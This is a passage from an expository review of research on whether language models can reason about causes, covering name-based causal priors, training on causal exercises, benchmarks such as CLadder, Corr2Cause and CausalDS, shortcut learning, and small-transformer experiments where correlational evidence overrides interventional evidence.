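### What a variable's name gives away

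In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from how well models identify causes by name. One of their tests used the Tübingen collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to decide which variable in each pair causes the other. Researchers had built the collection for algorithms that look for traces of causal direction in the measurements. This is difficult, and *LMPriors* (2022) reports that one such algorithm got only 58.7% of the directions right. A language model can ignore the measurements and work from the names. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which introduced a large set of causal tests called CaLM, also treats this use of names and descriptions as what distinguishes language models from traditional methods.

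Zečević and colleagues acknowledge the high accuracy that Kıcıman's team reported but deny that it demonstrates causal inference. They point out that the collection's creators don't guarantee all its answers, some of which are educated guesses. One pair is the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk that week. Doubtful answers are a defect, but random mistakes in an answer key would normally lower a good model's score. They would raise it only if the people who made the key and the people who wrote the training text made the same guesses.

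The larger difficulty is that a high score has at least three possible explanations. A model might have memorized the benchmark, memorized the causal fact from other text, or inferred the direction from other information about the things named. In the milk example, a person can tell that protein can't affect what week it is without having read about the study.

Later researchers have mostly tried to test the first explanation. In *DMCD* (2026), a language model proposes a causal graph from the names and descriptions of variables, and statistical tests then revise it. To check for memorised graphs, the researchers asked the model to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind their benchmarks and to identify the paper in which each data set had appeared. They found no evidence that memorised graphs explained their results. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*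 (2025) compares results on a standard benchmark with results on a data set whose variables the researchers constructed themselves, so that models were unlikely to have seen its graph. The gap between their method and an older one, which puts correlations into a language model's prompt, was smaller on the standard benchmark, as we would expect if memory helps the older method there.

Neither test separates remembering a causal fact from inferring it. *DMCD* notes that removing the descriptions isn't enough, because the names alone can carry the meaning. Removing the names as well leaves nothing to reason from. Zečević and colleagues ran into this limit with a textbook example about an earthquake, a burglar alarm and two neighbours who may telephone. GPT-4 sensibly replied that it couldn't tell whether "John calls" depended on the alarm, since it knew nothing about John, but the benchmark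 had no way to give credit for that answer.

In practice, it may not matter much whether a model remembers or infers the direction of cause and effect. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) compared the models of the time to a panel of experts from different fields. The models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet satisfactorily discover anything new. Such models could supply the assumptions that the theorem requires, for example that a drug can affect blood pressure. But variable names indicate only the usual direction of an effect, not its size.

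### Reading about experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text contains experiments as well as other people's causal conclusions. A learner is passive if it doesn't act, and data are observational if nobody intervened to produce them. People often confuse the two. The results of an experiment don't become observational when another scientist, or a language model, reads about them. Programmers' accounts of debugging also contain experiments, since they describe changing one line of code and seeing what happens.

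This reply is convincing, but it applies to less text than it might appear to. Most of the actions described in text are not interventions in Pearl's sense. The clinic's doctors, for example, chose whom to treat according to severity. A patient's post about recovering after taking a tablet has the same weakness. A report of a randomised trial avoids it, as does the programmer's test if nothing else changed between the two runs.

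Lampinen and colleagues built a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, to test what a passive learner can learn from records of experiments. Each episode had a new causal graph with new link strengths. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the effect on the others. It was then told which variable to maximise and chose the best intervention. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from records of these episodes and never acted during training.

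D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any of the training records. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler strategies could also have earned some reward, so the researchers compared the network's choices with those of four such strategies. Two used rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value, and two used correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's much more closely than any of these.

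In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment once on each of those five and not on the others, even for combinations of variables that had never appeared in its training.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained only to predict text. In a word game, choosing an object earned a reward if the object was unique in the feature that counted, which could be colour, shape or texture. In each of three trials, the model could change one feature of an object and see whether choosing it then earned a reward. It then had to choose from three objects, each unique in a different feature. Its context contained four example games, in which only two of the three features ever counted. Chinchilla succeeded when the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations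 or written reasoning, and it was most reliable with both.

This test shows that next-word prediction can produce a model that correctly uses the result of a new experiment. It leaves open whether the model would have thought of experimenting, because the example games demonstrated the whole strategy and the researchers had selected them for their good results.

The explanations can supply information that is missing from the outcomes. In a related task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so no number of examples could show which feature determined the reward. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects.

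All the results about discovering new causes depend on the system being able to experiment when tested. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network in the five-variable world had to intervene at that point rather than only watch, as the theorem would lead us to expect. The training records had taught the network a method for finding causes, but it learned the facts about each new world from its own experiments. The worlds were also small and had no feedback loops. Imitation can also fail if experts act on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked, because the learner then copies the action without learning the reason for it.

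### Teaching the rules directly

If ordinary text contains too few clear examples of causal inference, developers can write more. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) generated thousands of short exercises such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." Some exercises taught this rule, called transitivity, which holds under certain technical conditions. Others taught d-separation, a rule for using a causal graph to work out which variables should be statistically independent when certain others are held fixed. For example, if A affects C only through B, then A and C are independent among cases with the same value of B. If A and C are instead separate causes of B, they can become correlated when we look only at cases with the same value of B.

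A very small model (67 million parameters), trained from scratch on causal chains of three to six variables, also did well on chains of 7 to 15 variables, on branching graphs and on longer variable names. A model trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forwards could handle longer chains but not branching graphs. Randomly reversing some of the arrows during training solved this problem. The small model also did better than GPT-4 on d-separation.

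The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, on these exercises. They then tested it on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from statements about correlations that was not in its training. Its F1 score roughly doubled to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4, so some of the skill transferred. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1, so 0.37 is still low, and the exercises all assume that there are no hidden confounders.

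*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, May 2026) replaced the exercises with simulators. GPT-5 wrote structural causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Running a program with one equation replaced gives the correct answer to a question about an intervention. For a counterfactual, the program also searches for hidden conditions that fit what actually happened. The variables had meaningless four-letter names so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, attempt the questions, then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions.

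Three months earlier, *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared five ways of training a 14-billion-parameter model on seven kinds of causal calculation, including average treatment effects and several counterfactual quantities. The best was a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which rewards a response according to how it compares with the model's other responses to the same question. GRPO training on 3,500 questions raised accuracy to 93.5%, compared with 70.2% for training the model to imitate correct solutions.

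| Study | Test | Before training | After training | Larger model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha and colleagues | Yes/no questions on d-separation | 30% | 70% | – |
| Astorga and colleagues | New programs with meaningless names | 14.7% | 39.2% | GPT-5.5: 44.7% |
| Astorga and colleagues | Medical programs, absent from training | 18.3% | 31.1% | GPT-5.5: 60.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Numerical questions from CaLM | 27.2% | 93.5% | OpenAI o3: 55.4% |

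The gains are large, but they aren't all gains in causal reasoning. Guessing should get about half of a set of yes/no questions right, so a model that starts at 30% may be improving partly because it has learned how to answer. Chen and colleagues' sample question shows a more specific problem with their results. In an imaginary world, "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and in 5.11% of cases with high congestion. The question asks whether, in the low-congestion cases, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The answer key has "Yes", although high appearance would have been much less likely, because the formula behind the key subtracts in the opposite direction. On questions of this type, none of the untrained models scored above 32% and the trained model scored 90%, so some of the training probably taught the answer key's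 conventions. o3 scored 84% on questions about average treatment effects, where the intended convention may have been easier to infer.

Other results suggest that the trained model learned more than conventions. It scored 86.5% on questions that require an adjustment for confounders, compared with 40.7% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. It also scored 92% when questions contained irrelevant information and 86.5% when it had to notice that necessary information was missing. The method worked less well on some other models. Mistral-7B, for example, reached only 51.1% on the CaLM questions.

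In the simulator study, training on programs improved answers to medical questions in ordinary English more than training on English descriptions from the start did. But the transfer was limited. On the medical programs, the trained model scored 31.1%, while Qwen3-4B, a newer and only slightly larger model without this training, scored 39.6%.

In both 2026 studies, the question contains the causal relations. The simulator study gives the model the entire program, and Chen and colleagues' questions give the graph and the relevant probabilities. The models are practising the calculation that turned the clinic's table into 70% and 57.5%, but they aren't learning to decide whether the table calls for it. According to the theorem, data alone is not enough to make that decision.

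### The premise that fails

The argument that language models can't learn about causes combines the theorem with a false premise, that a model's training data are purely observational. Ordinary text also contains causal claims, reports of randomised trials and explanations of why things happened. The premise would be true of a system trained only on the clinic's 200 rows, with the columns labelled X, Y and Z.

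Text can carry information about interventions on patients even if we treat it as observational data on word frequencies. Applied to words, the theorem limits only what a model could know about interventions on the process that produces text, such as forcing every journal to publish its failed trials.

The theorem still holds, and it applies fully to anything new, such as those 200 unlabelled rows. Under mild assumptions, an analyst can sometimes recover part of a causal graph from patterns of independence, but here all three columns depend on one another, so there is no such pattern. A trial is therefore necessary unless someone has already written down the relevant facts about the drug.

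## What do tests of causal reasoning show?

The clinic's three columns all depend on one another, so their correlations don't reveal what causes what, but other patterns of correlation do. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Corr2Cause, a test built around such patterns and first released in 2023. In one question, A and C each correlate with B but are independent of each other, and the model has to decide whether A causes B.

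The answer is yes under the test's conditions, which exclude outside variables, causal loops and effects that happen to cancel out. A and C are independent, so neither affects the other directly, and each must have a direct link to B. If B caused A, A would also correlate with C, because C either causes B or is caused by it. The same argument rules out B causing C, so A and C must both cause B. If the only premise were that A correlates with B, the answer would be no, because B might cause A. A causal claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the stated correlations.

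Corr2Cause has over 200,000 questions about two to six variables. A model could get about 85% of them right by always answering no, so the main measure is F1, which gives that strategy zero. GPT-4 scored 0.29, not far above the 0.20 expected from random guessing, and the best of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without extra training scored 0.33. Fine-tuning raised one small model, RoBERTa-Large, to 0.95, but its score fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the causal claims and to 0.68 when they renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. Some of what it had learned carried over to the altered questions, but much of its apparent skill depended on the wording and letters it was trained on.

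Models trained to reason before answering do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave such models a standard method called the PC algorithm. It links every pair of correlated variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other variables. Next it looks for common effects, such as B in the example, and works out any other causal directions that follow. The last step is to check the causal claim against the result.

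OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.66 with all four steps in one prompt, and 0.84 when each step had its own prompt and a short program passed the results along. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.65 to 0.80. In the intermediate steps, o3-mini found the links and the common effects almost perfectly, which a model that had only memorised yes/no answers from the public data set couldn't have done. But the prompts told the models which algorithm to use, so the result shows that they could carry out a causal method, which is easier than choosing one.

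### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, supplies the causal graph and the probabilities. Its questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. A simple question might state that a drug directly affects recovery and that 40% of people recover without it and 60% with it, then ask whether giving the drug increases the chance of recovery. A program writes the questions and computes the answers, so researchers can generate new ones.

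Early models scored slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions, on which GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5.5, also with reasoning on, scored 94.7%. The researchers argue that such scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because the program that writes the questions leaves clues to the answers. Using such clues instead of the intended reasoning is called shortcut learning.

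Many questions about average treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". For the drug above, this is also the correct causal method, since nothing confounds the comparison. But the shortcut works even in questions with as many as seven probabilities. Suppose one of these described our clinic and began with the recovery rates for mild cases, 85% untreated and 95% treated. Comparing them gives the right answer, that the drug helps, without adjusting for severity. The shortcut would fail if the drug helped mild cases but harmed severe ones enough to reverse the average effect, and CLadder evidently has few questions like that.

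In the questions about collider bias, the correct answer depends only on the wording. A collider is an effect that two causes share, like B in the Corr2Cause example. The program shows the model a correlation between the causes that arises only among cases selected for that effect. The correct answer is always no if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if the question is whether it has no effect.

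To test how well clues like these predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it the length of the question, the presence of certain words, and a few of the probabilities, along with their products and comparisons. Without any information about the causal graph, it correctly answered 87% of the questions it hadn't seen in training.

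The forest first had to train on thousands of CLadder questions with their answers. Language models may have done the same, because CLadder's 41,748 demonstration questions have been public since 2023 and many websites have copied them. Clarke and colleagues also mention a report that the OpenAI model o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. In their own experiments, four open models that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All four passed 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 questions and 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which suggests the material was easy to learn.

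### What happens when information is missing

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal reasoner should need. Leaving out the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With the first probability, the second, or all of them removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

The small effect of removing the graph reflects the design of CLadder more than the models' reasoning. When a question lists recovery rates separately for mild and severe cases, a reader can easily infer that severity matters. If comparing two numbers usually gives the right answer whatever the graph, a model that guesses the graph and reasons correctly from it will lose very little accuracy. The experiment does show that a model can score high on CLadder without attending to the graph.

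The result for missing probabilities is stronger evidence of shortcuts, but Clarke and colleagues overstate it when they expect accuracy to fall to 50%. The collider questions, which make up 432 of the 9,866, don't need any numbers, so a perfect reasoner would gain about 2 points above chance from these alone. Basic causal reasoning can also show from the graph alone that one variable has no effect on another. These exceptions probably don't account for the whole 11 to 21 points. Clarke and colleagues found that the story used in a CLadder question is often enough to predict the answer, so models may also have guessed from the story.

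Their results for separate types of question count against the idea that shortcuts explain most of the models' success.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 94.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| Choice of adjustment method | 62.2% | 81.1% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
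| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 76.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% |

Deterministic counterfactuals are questions about what would have happened in a world without chance, such as whether a lamp would have been on if nobody had pressed a switch. The forest does no better than guessing on these, while the reasoning models get around nine in ten right. Yet the same models do badly on the collider questions, which have the simplest clue. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the models had mainly learned CLadder's patterns. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 15 points, although the model should be able to use a memorised shortcut without reasoning.

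The low collider scores might reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than a failure to understand colliders. A model that answered "no" to both forms of the question would score exactly 50%, and "no" is a natural reply to the question of whether a correlation means that one thing does not affect another. GPT-5.5, a recent model, scored 94.5% with reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token at a time from questions about overall probabilities, and ran each version 100 times. GPT-5.2 always answered the original version of one question correctly, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong nearly every time. On an almost identical question, its accuracy was 8% before any deletion, and several deletions raised it to nearly 100%. A person doing the calculation would hardly notice such changes. The experiment seems to have used the model with its reasoning mode off. Turning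 that mode on raises its score on this type of question from 74.9% to 99.1%, so the fragility may mostly affect answers that a model gives without working them out.

### The CounterBench discrepancy

If models have only learned CLadder's clues, they should do badly on a similar test from a different source. CounterBench is such a test, made up of counterfactual questions about formally described causal relations between things with abstract names. Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tried on it scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise.

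GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it in Clarke and colleagues' study, but other results indicate that it is able to answer the questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran CounterBench on six recent models. All six scored between 76.7% and 85.7%, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%.

The prompt is probably part of the explanation. Clarke and colleagues had the models answer in one word, which leaves a model no room to work through a chain of causes unless it reasons first. The original CounterBench results fit this explanation. Most of the models tested there also did about as well as guessing, and they did better with prompts that guided them through the problem step by step and let them backtrack. But the one-word limit shouldn't hurt a model that reasons before answering, and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning still got only 52.1% on CounterBench, compared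 with 93.4% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals.

A score that stays at 50% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without reasoning, looks more like the result of a faulty procedure than of a limit on the models. The answers might not have matched the labels, or the models might have given the same answer to nearly every question because they interpreted the questions differently from the people who wrote the answer key. Counting how often each model answered yes would help distinguish these possibilities. Until someone does this, the near-chance scores shouldn't count as evidence that the models can't reason about counterfactuals.

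The forest's 79.1% on CounterBench is also puzzling, because it did no better than guessing on the most similar questions in CLadder. The score therefore can't come from skill at counterfactuals learned there. More likely, certain wordings go with certain answers in CounterBench too. If so, the higher scores are weaker evidence of causal reasoning, since even 83.6% is only slightly above what a model could get from surface features alone.

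Wang and colleagues used CounterBench mainly for comparison with their own test, WhatIfBench, which has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions can't have an answer key, so GPT-5.4 grades the answers. It breaks each answer into causal steps, checks that the text supports them, and scores the whole answer on criteria such as whether it keeps to the imagined premise. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model on CounterBench, came fourth.

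WhatIfBench grades the steps of an answer, which makes it harder to earn credit with a plausible conclusion alone. But the grading checks whether each step states a clear causal connection, and a clearly stated connection can be false. Model rankings on the test also correlate strongly with a general index of model ability (0.94, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench). The test may therefore mostly measure how well models write thorough explanations.

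### Fresh data and permission to decline

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a more demanding test that appeared in July 2026 and has since been updated. For each problem, a program samples a new structural causal model and generates a table of data from it. A language model then writes a story that describes the causal relations in a realistic setting, and an automatic audit compares the story with the causal graph. The model being tested can write and run code but has no internet access. The story and data don't support an answer to some questions, and the model earns credit for declining to answer them.

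In one story, a field is irrigated if a subsidy for irrigation is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Permeability also affects soil erosion directly, and nobody has measured it. The model has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or report that the data can't identify this effect.

Reporting that is the right response. Fields with impermeable subsoil are never irrigated, so the data don't show how irrigation would affect them, and an average over all fields has to include them. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning a variable that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. Comparing fields with larger and smaller subsidies can therefore reveal the effect on fields that respond to the subsidy. Extending this to the other fields requires a further assumption, for example that irrigation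 has the same effect on every kind of soil, and the story doesn't include one.

Leban and colleagues gave twelve models a realistic exam of 100 tasks, a mix of problems based on real data sets, and a hard exam of 200 tasks. They ran each exam three times. The table gives pass rates on the tasks marked only as right or wrong, including those where the model should decline. The columns for all three runs give the share of a fixed set of these tasks that a model passed in every run.

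| Model | Realistic exam | All three runs | Hard exam | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 76.5% | 65.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 64.7% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% (with refusals) | 61.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
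| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 41.2% | 47.4% | 32.0% |

The four models not shown in the table scored between 66% and 77% on the realistic exam. That exam has only about 34 tasks of this kind, so each is worth about 3 percentage points and small differences between models mean little. GPT-6 Astra got between 32 and 33 tasks right on average, a lead too large to dismiss for that reason.

Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam is misleading because its provider's safety system refused some of the tasks. A refusal counts as a failure, even though it isn't evidence about causal reasoning. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues first tested the candidate stories on Fable 5.1 and dropped those that triggered a refusal. The model came second on this exam, with 85.4%. The two exams contain different problems, so we can't attribute the whole difference in scores to refusals, but the hard exam is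 the better measure of what this model can do.

All twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed in deciding whether the graph and data were enough to determine the effect. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be identified when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrument like the irrigation subsidy. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

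The hard exam also makes the data worse by replacing some important variables with several noisy measurements and including the true values in only a small part of the table. On an overall score that also counts numerical estimates, GPT-6 Astra dropped to fourth place and GLM 5.3 came first. Astra's weak point was its uncertainty intervals, which were supposed to contain the true effect 95% of the time. All the models fell short of that target. About three quarters of the misses were intervals centred near the true value but too narrow to include it. This is a serious fault in a data analyst, but it is more a failure of statistics than of causal reasoning.

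Memorization is a poor explanation for these results, because the problems are new and changing only the story and variable names made little difference to the scores. The generated questions could still contain patterns that hint at the answers. For instance, when a question mentions an unmeasured variable, the right response might often be to decline. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing models with a simple classifier trained on the same questions, which would be worth doing here too. This comparison will become more important because the CausalDS code, the realistic exam and its answers are now public, and developers may include them in the training data of later models.

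GPT-6 Astra's results are the best evidence so far from these tests that a language model can identify which causal conclusions the available information supports. This evidence applies when a story already describes what affects what, as the note on the clinic's table did.

### How people do on similar problems

Claiming an effect without enough evidence is also a common human mistake. Psychologists study it with contingency judgements, in which people see how often an outcome occurs with and without a possible cause. The usual measure is

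ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause)

Suppose 80 of 100 patients who took a tablet recovered, as did 40 of 50 who didn't take it. Both rates are 80%, so the difference between them (ΔP) is zero, and the figures are no evidence that the tablet works. People often think it does, because they notice the 80 patients who took it and got better. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (October 2025) gave language models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the outcome was equally likely with or without the possible cause. All the models tested tended to infer causal relations that the information didn't support.

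This is a different mistake from overlooking a confounder. The figures contain the relevant comparison, and the model only has to make it and base its answer on the result. But a ΔP of zero doesn't prove that a treatment is useless. If the clinic's doctors had given the drug to slightly fewer of the severe cases, the overall recovery rates could have been equal even though the drug helped. The right conclusion is that the figures don't show an effect, and a test should distinguish this from the claim that there is no effect.

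Dettki and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, compared models directly with people on problems about colliders. Imagine an alarm that goes off if there is smoke, steam or both, and suppose that smoke and steam are independent and each is present half the time. Three of the four equally likely combinations set off the alarm, and two of those three include smoke. Hence

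P(smoke | alarm) = 2/3

P(smoke | alarm, steam) = 1/2

If we know the alarm went off, learning that there was steam makes smoke less likely, because the steam already explains the alarm. This is called explaining away. If we don't know whether the alarm went off, learning about the steam doesn't change how likely smoke is. People tend to explain away too little, and they treat independent causes as if they were correlated.

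Dettki and colleagues asked people and four models how likely one variable was, given information about the others. GPT-3.5's answers often made little sense, but GPT-4o and Claude, both now old models, were often closer than people to what probability theory requires. We don't conclude that people lack causal reasoning because they explain away too little, so a model's departures from the correct probabilities in any of these tests don't prove that it lacks causal reasoning either. A correct answer isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning, because a model may have learned it from the many textbook examples about alarms.

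### What a pass has to rule out

A test can prevent models from relying on remembered causal facts by using invented names or reversing familiar effects. CLadder has versions that do this, and GPT-5.5 scored between 94% and 95% on them, about the same as on the ordinary questions. The model's success therefore doesn't depend on knowing what smoking or medicine does in the real world. But invented names don't remove patterns in how a program writes its questions. Researchers can keep the program private so that models can't learn these patterns from its output, or at least report how well a simple classifier scores after training on the program's questions. Such a classifier scores 87% on CLadder, so a model's result should be compared with that score rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

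GPT-5.2 leads the forest by only 5 points overall but by 40 points on deterministic counterfactuals, so averages can hide the most important evidence. The collider questions show that researchers who remove information from a question should also work out how well a perfect reasoner could do with what remains.

Pairs of questions with opposite answers would be more convincing than any of this. One such pair comes from reading the clinic's table in two ways, as showing either severity before treatment or blood pressure afterwards. The counts are the same in both questions, and the wording can be nearly the same. A system that ignores the causal story will give the same advice both times, so it will get one question of each pair right, however well it has learned the patterns in the numbers. It would score zero if researchers gave credit only when both answers were right.

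A system could still learn to associate "before treatment" with one answer and "afterwards" with the other. The test would therefore need causal graphs of many shapes, including some absent from the system's training, and several descriptions of each, since wording alone can change a model's answers. Some pairs should differ in whether the effect can be identified. In the irrigation story, for example, it could be identified if someone had measured permeability and some impermeable fields had been irrigated. A system that passed such a test might well be using rules it had learned from text, but those rules would have to track which variables affect which and what that implies about the effect of an intervention.

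## Why does a model follow causes in one prompt and correlations in another?

A model that gives a wrong causal answer may lack the ability to work out the right one, or may have the ability and not use it. It may also use the ability on the wrong evidence, for example by reasoning sensibly from a drug's reassuring name and ignoring the clinic's table. The wrong answer could look identical in all three cases. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing its context. If the model answers correctly after a change that doesn't give the answer away, it already had the ability.

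### Small models with conflicting evidence

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial worlds in which correlation and causation point in opposite directions. The main models have only 25.7 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 tokens, so they can't read English. Each world is a structural causal model with 5 to 12 variables. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder Z affects X and Y. If we leave out some curvature, the equations look like this:

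X = aZ + chance

Y = cX − bZ + chance

Here a, b and c are positive. Raising X raises Y, but a high Z raises X and lowers Y strongly enough to make X and Y correlate negatively. In one of these worlds the correlation was −0.86, while the estimated effect of X on Y was +0.53.

The model's context contains a few records from the world in question. An observational record lists the values of all the variables when nobody interferes. An interventional record, or probe, lists them after someone has set X to a chosen value. The model then predicts Y for five settings of X between −1 and 1, and Xun fits a straight line to the five answers. A line with a slope within 0.05 of zero counts as flat. Otherwise, a rising line counts as right and a falling one as reversed.

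| Records in the context | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result in the first row is unsurprising, because observational records alone can't reveal a hidden confounder's effect. Xun also trained models with this kind of context on different shares of interventional examples, from none to all. The predicted slopes became steeper, but their direction did not improve.

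The middle row is more informative because its contexts included two probes, which are evidence about the true effect, and the model still reversed the direction in 19 worlds. Giving it four probes did not change any of the three counts. Xun attributes this to training, where following correlations usually gave the right answer. Most training questions concerned pairs of variables without a strong confounder, and for such pairs the correlation gives the right direction.

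### Noise, and what happens when the records disappear

Some reversals are unavoidable because each probe gives a single random draw of Y, so a set of four can show the wrong direction by chance. Xun simulated a perfect reader that always fits the best line to its four probes, and it got the direction wrong 26% of the time. Averaging its answers over eight fresh sets of probes reduced this to 9%, which Xun treats as the measurement's noise floor. All counts in the table use the same averaging.

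A floor of 9% means four or five reversals in 50 worlds, and the model with only interventional records had four. The chance that noise would produce 19 or more is

P(R ≥ 19) ≈ 0.00000003, where R ~ Binomial(50, 0.09)

The rows of the table come from separately trained models, each tested on the kind of context it was trained with, so the table doesn't show one model changing its answer when its context changes. To test this, Xun deleted the observational records from the context of the model trained on mixed records, without changing its weights. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, and its slopes averaged 56% of the true ones. With mixed records, the average had been slightly negative.

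Nine worlds is a small sample, but larger tests on the same model gave similar results. With four probes and one observational record, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds. With two observational records it was right in 22, and with four in 17, while reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11. Another test kept four observational records but replaced their numbers with zeros. Over 33 worlds, this raised correct answers from 16 to 25 and cut reversals from 9 to 1. Using numbers from a different world instead had an intermediate effect. So the contents of the records affected the model much more than their mere presence did.

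Xun concludes that the ability lies in the weights and that the context switches it on or off.

### How far the result reaches

This conclusion has a problem because the true effect was positive in every test world, so a model that always predicted a rising line would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found signs of this tendency when testing the models on worlds built from CLadder's causal graphs, where effects can be positive or negative. The model trained only on probes predicted that 24 of 27 negative effects were positive, and the one trained on mixed records did so for 25. Deleting the observational records may therefore have brought out a tendency to predict positive effects as well as an ability to read probes. The models did get some information from the probes, since they tended to predict larger effects where the true positive effects were larger.

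Xun then retrained both models on worlds with positive and negative effects. The model trained only on probes learned to infer the direction of an effect, and its slopes averaged 74% of the true ones on worlds like those in its training. The model trained on mixed records produced slopes near zero. Observational records clearly interfere with the use of better evidence, but in this version they seem to have kept the model from learning to use it at all.

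The larger replication, with 0.93 billion parameters, is weaker than its reversal rates suggest. The model trained on mixed records reversed 14 of the 44 worlds in which its output was usable (32%), and the model trained on probes reversed 3 of 50 (6%). But the two models were right about equally often (12 of 44 worlds and 14 of 50), and most of the probe-trained model's answers were flat. At this size, the observational records changed the kind of mistakes more than their number. Xun used the same number of training steps as for the small models and can't say whether the larger ones needed more training or different settings.

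Retraining the small mixed-record model from other random starting points gave 18 or 19 reversals each time, so the main result isn't an accident of one training run. But the study is one researcher's work on one family of artificial worlds. It makes it plausible that a network can ignore good evidence because of what else is in the context. Only experiments in ordinary language can show whether large models do this too.

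### Stories told backwards

In the closest parallel, *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated short stories from known chains of causes. In one, an art exhibition drew a sophisticated crowd, which led to a wine tasting, whose success made a charity fundraiser possible. The story states every causal link but mentions the effects before their causes. Graduate students who hadn't seen the underlying chains recovered the correct order from over 98% of a sample of stories.

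GPT-4o did very well when a story told events in causal order and much worse when it told them in reverse, particularly if the story was long. The model tended to treat whichever event was mentioned first as the cause. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or providing worked examples didn't solve the problem.

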